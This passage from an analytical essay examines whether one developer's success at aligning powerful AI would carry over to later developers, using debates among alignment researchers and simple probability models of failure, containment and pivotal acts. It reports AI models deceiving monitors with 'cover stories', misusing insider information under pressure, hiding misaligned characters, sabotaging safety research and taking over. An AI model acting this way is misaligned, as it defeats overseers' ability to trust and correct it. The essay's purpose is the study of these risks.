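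Karnofsky doesn't expect market incentives to produce most of this. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, he would find the situation "pretty nerve-wracking", because so many players might skip the extra effort. He also doesn't rule out force, since governments might have to take drastic action on limited information if somebody seemed about to deploy a dangerous system.

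The plan needs time as well as goodwill. In Karnofsky's more detailed version, the leader has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. If the lead were only about three months, as it is today over the best open-weight models, the leader could publish a technique or patch a lot of software, but could hardly negotiate a merger or help set up an international inspectorate. Most of the political work would have to begin before anyone had an aligned system to help with it. Karnofsky urges companies to start practising now, for example by deciding case by case whether to publish their research.

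### How many failures can the world tolerate?

None of this requires every developer to succeed. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky argues that if aligning AI of roughly human level turns out to be cheap and easy, aligned systems could end up "greatly outnumbering" misaligned ones. People and their aligned systems could then use their numbers to push for standards and monitoring that suppress misaligned systems, which might further increase their advantage.

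He concedes that a misaligned minority might still cause a catastrophe, but he doesn't think that is the right default guess. Like Christiano, he points out that people who want to cause mass destruction have not managed it so far. Even if an attack killed most people, the survivors would have most of the AIs on their side and might be able to stop the attackers.

Karnofsky considers three main objections: AI may outgrow its supervisors too quickly, human-level ability may be hard to get without dangerous ambitions, and attack may be much easier than defence. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right, but the chance that at least one is right could be much higher. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be about one in five. An objection could be right without ruling out success, though, and he claims only a "nontrivial" chance,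 meaning more than 10%, of avoiding an AI takeover if the effort to prevent one hardly grows. Later, in a 2025 interview, he gave roughly even odds of things going well even if humanity stayed reckless.

The number of aligned systems may matter less than how powerful they are. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the world might tolerate misalignment in weaker AIs, but not in the most powerful ones. He fears that aligned defenders six months behind would lose, because the stronger system could think of an attack they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned system, and he expects the alignment tax to set a company back by more than three months.

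Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might transform the economy, disagreed. He thought a six-month delay "seems fine" because rolling out physical infrastructure takes years, and so would a takeover. He added that anyone who accepts Buterin's view should be much happier about a world where just one lab solves alignment.

How reliably developers must repeat an alignment success therefore depends largely on how much advantage a lead gives. If Davidson is right, one aligned system near the frontier might protect everybody even if the other developers fail. If Kokotajlo is right, 99 successes may not help if the one failure is the leader's. At every stage, the aligned systems must together be able to stop the strongest misaligned system or group of misaligned systems. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the debate, pointed out that several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned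 rival would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

Tyre's case for striking first depends on the same question. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, he accepts that his argument does not hold as stated if the decisive weapons lack the properties he describes and the strongest systems are never far ahead of the next strongest. He thinks the weapons probably have those properties. Christiano expects gradual progress, so he has more reason to hope for small gaps between systems. He has also long argued that developers can learn a great deal from failures before the critical try, which would help more of them have an aligned system ready.

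### Is a strong enough defence a pivotal act?

In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky and Critch argued over Critch's idea of an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part of it. He thought the process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece and wouldn't alarm everyone as one company's plan to change the world would.

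Yudkowsky asked how the "world global dictatorship" that would run the devices would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he uses the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are. He suggested that Critch's version sounded milder because it was vague.

Other readers objected that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated, take in data from all over the world and receive constant updates, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it. They added that a false alarm would lead to an attack on somebody's property, perhaps in Russia or China.

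Yudkowsky is right that dividing the work among many governments does not make the monitoring less intrusive, but it matters who does the monitoring. Police forces use coercion too, and most people would rather have one than leave policing to whichever company owns the best weapons. Kokotajlo wants international control of AGI development, which would be a single authority only in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is one. A commenter replied that each of the Council's five permanent members has a veto, and that two of them, the United States and China, are racing each other to AGI.

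One alignment theorist, who shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", prefers "AI defense system" for a defence against unaligned AI. The term doesn't specify what form the defence takes, and it avoids arguments about burning chips. But somebody still has to meet the hard technical requirement of designing an aligned AI capable enough to be used in the defence, so the proposal is closer to Yudkowsky's view on that point than it sounds.

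Another critic of the term "pivotal act" compares the problem to keeping a nuclear power station safe. Heroic firefighters may occasionally save a station, but most of its safety comes from layers of protection that stop small faults from spreading. Defenders of the term answer that many helpful measures together may never end the danger, and that asking for a pivotal act at least forces planners to say what would.

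That challenge to gradual strengthening is fair, because in the example with three modest improvements, another 50 tries under the same conditions would raise the risk from about 12% to about 22%. Unless the tries stopped, each new generation of systems would have to be enough safer than the last to keep the total risk small.

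## Is a solution that is hard to find also hard to copy?

Some solutions that take decades to discover can be copied in an afternoon. Others, such as difficult surgical operations, are explained in textbooks, yet most people who attempt them fail. People who call alignment hard usually mean that nobody has found a way to do it. Once one developer has succeeded, copying that success could still be either easy or hard for a second.

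Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of finding a method that works. The chance that at least one of them finds one is 41%. If one does, and the other four must each find their own, the chance that all four succeed is one in 10,000. If each of the four instead has an independent 95% chance of copying the first developer's method, the chance that all four succeed is 81%. If copying works only half the time, that chance falls to 6%. The original 10% does not affect these last two figures.

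### A textbook and a reactor core

Yudkowsky has made comparisons that support both answers. In his 2022 essay for MIRI, he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He thinks people with this textbook could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also thinks human science could solve alignment if it had a century and unlimited retries.

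His example from machine learning is the activation function, a small formula that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. For the field's first decades, most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve given by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A network learns by sending an error signal back through its layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by several factors, including the slope of its activation function. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so ten layers can shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size, and the early layers then learn almost nothing. ReLU, which replaced the sigmoid, is max(x, 0). Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so it doesn't shrink the signal there. Researchers took decades to find, test and adopt ReLU, but copying it takes one line of code.

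If the first alignment method that works is like ReLU, later developers should have little trouble copying it once they hear of it. But ReLU had two advantages that an alignment method might lack. Anyone who tried it could soon see that the network learned better, and they already wanted a better network. A developer that copies an alignment method into a system smarter than its own staff may be unable to tell reliably whether the method worked. The method may also make its product slower or more expensive.

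Yudkowsky's other comparison, the nuclear core, suggests that copying would be harder. If safety depends on properties that people must actively maintain, a second operator with the plans must also preserve those properties through every change it makes and notice when one starts to weaken. Many countries run nuclear power stations, so organisations can repeat this kind of success, but they do it with trained staff and inspectors whom they pay every year. A company that copies 95% of the leader's work but drops one safeguard to save computing power may get none of the safety.

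The two comparisons are compatible, because a textbook could explain how to run a reactor. They also describe different times. The textbook contains what people would know after a century, whereas Yudkowsky expects them to face the first critical try with "metaphorical sigmoids", meaning complicated methods that break easily. If a leader succeeded within the next few years anyway, its method would probably be messy and only partly understood even by its own staff, and later developers would have to copy that method. The first solution might therefore be hard to copy even if the final one is easy. The most dangerous period would then be the years between them, and one of the best uses of the first aligned AI would be to find a simpler version of whatever had worked.

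### What the scales of difficulty measure

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph of opinions about how hard alignment is, from trivial to impossible. The landmarks in between were the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Hubinger uses the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks that if developers only have to train away misbehaviour they can easily detect, alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine and they will manage. He thinks the Apollo level is still very possible, and he is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

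Olah's graph orders the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP by how hard they are to achieve the first time, but the order for copying them is quite different. A proof about P versus NP might be the hardest of the three to find, but any student could download it the next day. Copying a steam engine requires a competent workshop. Apollo is the hardest to copy. Much of its engineering is public, yet more than fifty years later no other country has landed a person on the Moon. Someone who places alignment at the far end of the graph has therefore said very little about how hard it would be for later developers to copy a solution.

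Readers disagree about what the graph measures. In the comments on Michael Dickens's essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, one reader took it to show the total effort required, perhaps in hours of work of any kind. Another reading is that it compares the kinds of safety problem involved. Even if the graph shows total effort, it doesn't show whether each developer must put in all those hours again.

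Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, also from 2023, has a more detailed scale that is easier to use for this purpose. It orders the possibilities by which technique would be enough to align a system powerful enough to transform the world. The answers in the right-hand column below are inferences from his descriptions, and they assume a later developer with money and good engineers but no special talent for alignment.

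| Level | What would be enough | Could an ordinary later developer repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special, because models do the common-sense version of what people ask | Yes, unless it trains them towards an obviously bad goal |
| 2–3 | Reinforcement learning from human ratings, or from an AI's ratings as well (Constitutional AI) | Yes, since the methods are public and improve the product |
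| 4–5 | AI systems that help people supervise other AIs, and later do research on supervision | Probably, if it has good aligned models to help |
| 6 | Supervision that also examines what happens inside the model | Only with specialists, or with tools from the leader |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Hardly ever alone, though it might use the leader's findings |
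| 8 | A theory of how models generalise, worked out in advance | Yes if the theory is simple and public, otherwise no |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | Only by abandoning its existing models |
| 10 | Nothing | There is no success to repeat |

Repeatability gets worse from level 4 to level 7, but it may improve at level 8, where the solution might be something a textbook could explain. Martin sees the biggest jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. In 2023 he placed the methods then in use between levels 2 and 3. He thought that was roughly what GPT-4 needed, and that the next model might already need level 5.

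His scale rests on two assumptions. Beyond level 3, he assumes that a model which understands its situation and earns perfect ratings from people has probably learned to predict what its raters want to see instead of pursuing the intended goal. Beyond level 7, he assumes a "sharp left turn", in which a system suddenly becomes so much more capable that earlier methods stop working and experiments on it are no longer safe. A developer at level 3 can therefore check its copy of the leader's method by observing how the model behaves, while a developer at level 8 would have to trust the theory behind the method.

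Developers also have less reason to copy the methods at higher levels. Training on human ratings makes a model more useful to customers, so companies adopted it without anyone asking them to. According to a follow-up essay, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, alignment becomes harder to verify further up the scale, and alignment research overlaps less with capabilities research. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, told researchers that the world is only as safe as its least safe model, so they should invent methods good enough to give companies a competitive advantage. Methods at levels 2 and 3 already do this. A commercial advantage is hard to imagine at level 7, where the work consists of confining a dangerous system and studying it for a long time.

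Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three broader groups of scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing methods such as Constitutional AI are largely sufficient, and any competent developer could repeat a success. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one, and a developer that announced a success would be mistaken. The intermediate ones require a substantial scientific effort and include most of the cases that matter for later developers. At the easier end, developers keep adjusting methods like Constitutional AI until they work, which a patient, ordinary company could do. At the harder end, the best hope is to understand models' internal mechanisms. Anthropic saw its job in the intermediate scenarios as finding safe training methods and spreading them, so it was counting on other companies being able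 to copy them.

Anthropic also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, nobody could tell from good test results before then which level of the scale applies. In a world at level 7, a later developer could copy the leader's level 3 methods, get the same good results, and then repeat the leader's failure.

It also matters what Martin means by a technique working "well enough". This could mean that it keeps working however intelligent the system becomes, or only that it aligns a system that can lower the overall risk, for example by doing alignment research. Leike's plan relies on the second, lower standard, which is reasonable for a leading developer that intends to stop at such a system and use it. But the method then works only up to some level of intelligence. Another company can safely copy it for an equally intelligent system,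 but may not be safe using it on a more intelligent one, and perhaps nobody will know where the limit is.

### How likely do researchers think failure is?

Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in early 2026, reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, in January cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Today's models had turned out more aligned than he expected, and he thinks AI systems can help keep other AI systems in check. A month earlier, Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

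In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso argues that models learn what is good from pretraining and that later training easily pushes them towards it. In one experiment he cites, a model playing a stock trader used inside information when its managers put it under pressure. The rate fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged this and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it. He concludes that the model was trying to do what people wanted and had misread them. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a simple lie detector that read its internal activity, and the rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. That is a large improvement, but a superintelligence that lied 5% of the time would still be alarming.

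If he is right, alignment is easy to find and easy to copy, because every developer pretrains on much the same human writing. Some worry that models behave well only because they are too weak to misbehave. His strongest argument against this is that people can read the models' reasoning, and it is mostly honest. That premise now looks less secure, because insiders quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

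More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills about unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They said researchers had found no technical solution. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. The sources are anonymous and their fears are not measurements, but they concern the two leading companies. If neither has a solution, later developers have nothing to copy yet, though they may have similarly powerful models within months.

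Other researchers fall between these positions. Leike, who says developers are still working "on easy mode", accepts that they can improve their safeguards a little with each model, but told Transformer that being solvable doesn't mean the problem has been solved. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over the dangers of AI, Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that the estimate covers ten years and applies if proper safeguards are missing, and that Hubinger considers current risks low.

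These figures measure different things. Dalrymple's covers extinction caused by AI if alignment research were frozen, and Hubinger's has a ten-year limit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that leave most people alive. None of these figures is an estimate of how often a later developer would fail.

If there are 100 independent critical tries, as in the earlier example, and a single failure kills everyone, then anyone who puts the total risk at 5–8% would have to believe that only about one try in 1,200 to 2,000 fails. Hardly anyone thinks that careless companies are this reliable. So a low estimate must depend on something else, such as few tries, good containment, or a strong link between developers' results. Garriga-Alonso's view implies a strong link, because if human writing makes one company's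 models decent, it should do the same for the others.

### How much depends on effort

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says existential risk from misalignment is "very elastic to how much people try". Transformer reports his view that it could fall to 7%, given the political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety. The AI researcher Stuart Russell also thinks safe, aligned AI is possible, but he thinks companies will not build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the level of risk society accepts from nuclear reactors.

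Greenblatt's 7% is for a world that tries hard together, so it isn't the failure rate of one careful company. But if effort matters so much for the world, it presumably matters for each developer too, so a method that the leader repeats easily may fail for other developers. Suppose careful developers fail in 1% of critical tries and careless ones in 10%. If careful developers make 90 of the 100 tries and careless ones make ten, the chance of at least one failure is 86%, compared with 63% if everyone is careful. The ten careless tries would account for more than half of the expected failures.

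An average success rate can therefore hide most of the danger. Raising the careful developers from 99% to 99.9% would only reduce the total risk from 86% to about 68%. Raising the careless ones to 99% would reduce it slightly more, and would probably be easier, since they would only have to do what the careful developers already do.

Dickens describes how a lack of effort could be fatal even if alignment is easy. In his example, the leading company knows how to align a superintelligence, but the work takes time. Its chief executive skips the work, either because he fears a competitor will get there first or because he wants the power. A careful company in the lead would help, but Dickens doesn't think any frontier company has shown convincingly that it would act well in that position. A company several months behind the leader would be under even more pressure to skip the work.

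### Does success with weaker models carry over to stronger ones?

Almost everything people know about alignment comes from models that could not have killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much of it applies to stronger models, and this is perhaps their deepest disagreement. The question matters to every developer that copies a method to build something more powerful.

Yudkowsky argues that developers must train a system where mistakes are survivable and then rely on it where they are not. He thinks a system limited to abilities it has practised safely millions of times couldn't do anything large enough to stop the next developer. For example, developers couldn't train a system to burn all the GPUs through a thousand failed attempts, because people would notice. The system's abilities therefore have to extend far beyond its training, and its alignment has to extend equally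 far.

He also expects greater intelligence to change the problem, because a more intelligent system has new options in the world and new ways of thinking. A fault that developers had patched may then return in another form. Some faults may have no harmless early version. For example, a weak model never has a real chance to kill and replace its programmers, so nobody can observe what it would do if it had that chance.

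In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that no single system would have to go straight from safe exercises to nanotechnology. He expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases, so each system will have had recent training at nearly its current level. He also expects the first AIs that carry out great technological projects to combine many small skills, each learned with quick feedback, in large collaborations that at first include many humans.

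Christiano offers animal breeding as a rough comparison. If people had bred humans for friendliness and obedience, he thinks, the results would quite likely hold across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully continued the process, it might break down only far beyond current human abilities. This is encouraging for systems somewhat cleverer than people, but much less so for the extremely powerful ones that might follow. Christiano also says the relevant questions about how models generalise are subtle and mostly unanswered.

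They also disagree about how much developers can learn beforehand. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could create future problems early, in weak models, but says they would have to predict all the problems that matter, produce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work later. Christiano answers that they can already study the most important problem, a model that behaves well in order to deceive its overseers. In his view, developers die if they fail to solve it, but once it is solved they can see the remaining problems and work on those. So he doesn't think hidden later problems change the overall odds much.

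This reply seems sound if there is time to deal with the remaining problems once they become visible. A leader that is a year ahead might have that time, but a later developer hurrying to catch up might not, unless the leader tells it what the problems were.

Researchers have since built much of what Christiano had in mind. They make "model organisms", models deliberately given some form of misalignment, to study it and test possible fixes. Hubinger expects careful tests on such models to provide the best evidence for a future training method. In late 2025, he thought researchers were only just becoming able to study the problem he fears most, reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks. The early failures have been as informative as Christiano predicted, but nobody knows yet whether the lessons will hold for a superhuman system.

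Hubinger's essay also describes how they could fail to hold. A pretrained model can play many characters, including its own guess at how a superintelligence would behave. A weak model plays that part badly, so reinforcement learning selects against it. A stronger model plays it well and earns reward for doing so, and that character may be misaligned and good at hiding. Hubinger thinks crude misbehaviour such as blackmail comes from easily recognised characters that resemble fictional AIs. In early 2024 he gave a 10–15% chance that training would select misaligned characters with catastrophic results. If this is right, two companies could use the same recipe and get different characters because one started from a more capable model.

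Garriga-Alonso disputed this in an online exchange with him. No superintelligence wrote any of the training data, so he expects misaligned characters to remain roughly human and to misbehave in ways people can verify. He also thinks alignment can pass from one generation of models to the next. An aligned model helps supervise its successor, which ends up only slightly smarter and is no smarter for most of its training. If each step works, the whole series works, as in a proof by induction.

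But a proof by induction needs a step that never fails. If each generation had a 98% chance of passing on its alignment, twenty generations would all succeed only about two times in three. Hubinger's main fear is that a misaligned model would sabotage safety research. It could do this without being able to take over the world, by aligning its successor to itself and leaving the rest to that successor. He also argued that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. Another participant objected that this depends on how capabilities are measured, because the length of the tasks that AI can do grows exponentially while combined benchmark scores have been rising in a fairly straight line. Neither measure directly shows whether the older model can still check the newer one's work, which is what matters for supervision.

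Dickens uses the history of steam power as an example of a failed step. Thomas Savery patented a steam-powered pump in 1698. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which pumps had never needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Likewise, an AI company might align one model, scale it up, and find a fault that a little tinkering would fix if the new system allowed it. Dickens guesses that there is a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment even if alignment is easy and carries over to superintelligence. A commenter objected that AI development is much more continuous than the step from pumps to vehicles. The commenter argued that new faults can appear at any step but aren't necessarily likely at every step, especially after several steps without one.

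That objection is strongest for a company that takes small steps. The leader more or less has to, because it discovers each level of capability as it goes. A latecomer with the leader's recipe and a new data centre could go from a harmless model to a dangerous one in a single training run, and so face the leap that Yudkowsky describes even if the leader never had. It could avoid this by training the models in between, which would delay it by months, or by having the leader's aligned model check its work at each stage, which would require the two companies to trust each other.

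## What does one success say about the next developer's chances?

A leader that succeeds at alignment has one data point about how hard it is. A simple probability model shows how much the leader can reasonably conclude from that success. The model's numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often developers succeed at aligning systems that could cause a catastrophe.

### If everyone knew the success rate

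As in the earlier examples, suppose that developers' results are independent and that each developer has the same known chance of success, p. Then the probability that n later developers all succeed is pⁿ. For ten developers, this is about 0.35 if p is 0.9 and about 0.90 if p is 0.99.

On these assumptions, the leader's success is no evidence about anyone else's chances. If p is known to be 0.1, the leader was lucky and the next developer's chance is still 0.1, just as rolling a six with a fair die doesn't make another six more likely.

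### If nobody knows how hard alignment is

People who put the chance of success at 10% are rarely sure of that number. They may think that alignment is probably very hard but could turn out to be fairly easy. If they do, one developer's success should make them more optimistic about the next developer's chances.

A beta distribution is a convenient way to describe such a belief. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives each possible success rate p a weight proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Its mean is a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b, so the chance of a second success after one is (a + 1)/(a + b + 1).

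Under the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), every success rate p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that the first developer succeeds is the average of p, which is 1/2. The chance that the first two both succeed is the average of p², which is 1/3. The chance that the second succeeds if the first has is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

| Belief before anyone has tried | Chance that the first succeeds | Chance that the second succeeds, after one success | Chance that the next ten all succeed, after one success |
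|---|---|---|---|
| p is known to be 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Beta(10, 90) | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.000000004 |
| Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.026 |

Two people can therefore both start with an estimate of 10% and disagree sharply after the same success. Beta(0.2, 1.8) puts most of its weight on very low success rates but allows for much higher ones, so one success raises the estimate from 10% to 40%. Beta(10, 90) is roughly the belief of someone who has seen ten of a hundred attempts succeed, so one more success raises the estimate only to about 11%. Someone else might think there is a 10% chance that every developer would succeed and a 90% chance that none would, in which case one success would make them certain that the next developer will succeed too.

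A first success is therefore normally evidence that alignment is easier than people feared. Someone who expects one developer to barely succeed and all later ones to fail needs more than pessimism about the first attempt. They must have been very confident beforehand that the success rate was low for everyone, or they must think the leader has something the others lack.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) derives the same arithmetic from an economic model of two firms. Each firm's technology has a probability λ of being unsafe, with a correlation ρ between the two. If one firm's technology proves safe and the other firm has run no tests of its own, the other firm's risk falls from λ to λ(1 − ρ). A Beta(a, b) distribution corresponds to ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). For Beta(0.2, 1.8), ρ is 1/3, so the risk falls from 0.9 to 0.6, which matches the 40% chance of success in the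 table.

Choi and colleagues assume a positive correlation because developers build their systems in similar ways. The strength of the correlation between real developers is partly an empirical question, and comparisons of companies and of repeated training runs provide some evidence.

Correlation also raises the chance that everybody succeeds. After one success under the uniform prior, the next ten developers all succeed with probability 2/12, or about 17%. If their outcomes were independent, each with a 2/3 chance of success, the probability would be only 1.7%. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, a little over three in ten, but correlated failures cluster because almost everyone succeeds if alignment is easy and many fail if it is hard. If one uncontained failure would kill everyone, it is better for failures to be clustered than spread out.

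Within one company, correlated failures have the opposite effect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines defence in depth, in which a developer uses several protections so that if some fail, others still work. If all of them fail under the same conditions, the extra ones add nothing. So if every company relied on the same few techniques, the chance of no failures at all might be higher, but each company would have less protection if those techniques shared a flaw.

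### Would survivors always see a success?

One odd objection is that survivors might learn nothing from the leader's success. If a failure on the first critical try would have killed everyone, any survivors would see a success, however hard alignment was.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes this kind of argument about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. It argues that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would have left no observers.

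Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In his example, a supervolcano might end life on Earth before any given generation, and a man called Jack belongs to a very late one. Once Jack knows that, he learns nothing more from the absence of past fatal eruptions. But the large number of past generations is itself strong evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

Thomas compares this with fishing. Someone whose net has six-inch holes catches only large fish and usually learns nothing about small ones. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. Her conclusion should depend on all her evidence, not on whether she could have caught a small fish.

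His argument seems right, and it carries over to AI. Suppose the success rate for developers is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The world is nine times as likely to survive the leader's critical try if the rate is 90%, so survivors should be 90% confident in the higher rate and put the next developer's chance at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. This is the ordinary calculation, without any adjustment for the fact that only survivors can make it.

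### When the leader's result is a poor guide

One success is a reason for more optimism about every developer, but the leader may be unusually careful, so it would be a mistake to give a careless developer the same odds as a careful one. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, careful developers succeed 99% of the time and careless ones 90%. If it is hard, careful ones succeed 50% of the time and careless ones 5%. A careful leader's success raises the chance that alignment is easy from 50% to 66%. Another careful developer's chance of success then rises from about 75% to 83%, and a careless one's from about 48% to 61%.

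Being behind may make developers less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Unsafe choices came partly from fear of falling behind and from what the opponent did, not only from participants' attitudes to risk. Real AI companies might be even less careful, because they would impose most of the risk on others, whereas participants bore all the risk they took.

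A later developer might also do better than the formula predicts by learning the leader's method. For example, if a developer would have a 40% chance on its own, has an even chance of obtaining the method, and would succeed with it 95% of the time, its overall chance is about 68%. The beta model leaves this out because it treats each developer as making a fresh attempt at the same problem.

The most serious worry is that the leader's alignment success may be false. Choi and colleagues describe a test that never flags a safe system as unsafe and detects an unsafe one with probability β. If λ is the chance that a system is unsafe before testing, the chance that it is unsafe after a clean result is λ(1 − β)/(1 − βλ). Suppose 90% of systems are unsafe and the test catches 90% of those. After a clean result, there is still a 47% chance that the leader's system is unsafe.

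The second developer's chance falls as well. Under Beta(0.2, 1.8), it is 40% if the leader really succeeded and 0.2/3, or about 7%, if the leader failed. Weighting these by the 53% chance of a true success and the 47% chance of a false one gives 24%. If the test detects nothing, perhaps because misaligned systems recognise it and behave well, the second developer's chance stays at 10%. If that developer uses the same test and also gets a clean result, the two results may still be very little evidence of alignment.

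Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw a technology once it proves unsafe, with no further harm. This assumption is reasonable for many products but not for a critical try. In their model, a firm may even wait to learn from its rival's experience. A later AI developer could do that only if the world survived the leader's mistake.

### Waiting compared with a pivotal act

The model can also include containment. Let L be the number of later developers, each with one critical try. Let f be the chance that a try fails, and d the chance that containment stops a failure. Each try then causes a catastrophe with probability f(1 − d), and the world survives all of them with probability (1 − f(1 − d))ᴸ. With ten later developers, this gives:

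| Failure rate f | Containment rate d | Chance of surviving all ten | Risk from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The world is far safer in the last row than in the first, although half of the developers fail. Without containment, the failure rate would have to be about 0.5% to give the same 95% chance of survival.

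Now suppose the leader could instead carry out a pivotal act that would prevent all ten tries but would itself cause a catastrophe with probability r. If survival is all that matters, the leader should act when

r < 1 − (1 − f(1 − d))ᴸ

and wait when r is higher. The last column of the table therefore also gives the break-even point. With no containment and a failure rate of 10%, even an act with a 60% chance of disaster would be better than waiting. With 99% containment, an act with a 6% chance of disaster would be worse than waiting, even if half of the later developers fail. When f(1 − d) is small, the break-even risk is roughly L × f × (1 − d), which is easy to work out in one's head.

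A leader that knows the risk of its act can turn the formula round. Waiting is better if

d > 1 − (1 − (1 − r)^(1/L))/f.

If an act carries a 20% risk and ten developers try later, not acting is safer only if containment stops more than 78% of misaligned systems when a tenth of the tries fail, or more than 96% when half fail. With 100 tries and a 10% failure rate, containment would have to stop nearly 98%. People who agree about the failure rate can therefore disagree about whether to act if they disagree about containment, as Yudkowsky and Christiano do.

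The leader's success changes this comparison because it lowers the expected failure rate. Under the uniform prior, the world has a 17% chance of surviving the next ten tries with no containment, and a 73% chance if containment stops 90% of failures. The break-even risks are therefore 83% and 27%. If the failure rate were known to be one third, its average here, the survival chances would be 1.7% and 71%. So whether developers fail together matters a great deal without containment, but hardly at all with good containment.

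The comparison assumes that a pivotal act which avoids disaster also stops the other developers. In the row where waiting gives a 60% chance of survival, an act with a 20% risk of disaster might stop them only half the time and otherwise leave things as they were. The chance of survival would then be 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 64%, which is a very small gain for an attack on every other AI company.

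It also counts only survival. A world in which one company permanently decides who may own computers scores the same as one in which people still govern themselves, and a war that kills a hundred million people doesn't count. Anyone who cares about these things would require the act's risk to be well below the break-even level.

The quantities are also related. Aligned systems would do most of the containing, so if alignment is harder than expected, there will be more failures and fewer defenders. If Critch is right that planning a pivotal act makes rivals hurry, the plan also raises f. The leader could wait to choose until it sees how the second developer fares, although by then the second developer might be strong enough to resist.

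### The unilateralist's curse

So far, only one leader has been weighing a pivotal act. If alignment is repeatable, several developers will have systems that could attempt one, and each will estimate for itself whether the act is worth the risk.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies decisions of this kind. In its model, N agents all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can take an action alone. Each estimates the action's value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of estimating its value as positive, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

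When the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each agent has about a 16% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. The agent who makes the most optimistic mistake decides for everyone, so this can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless.

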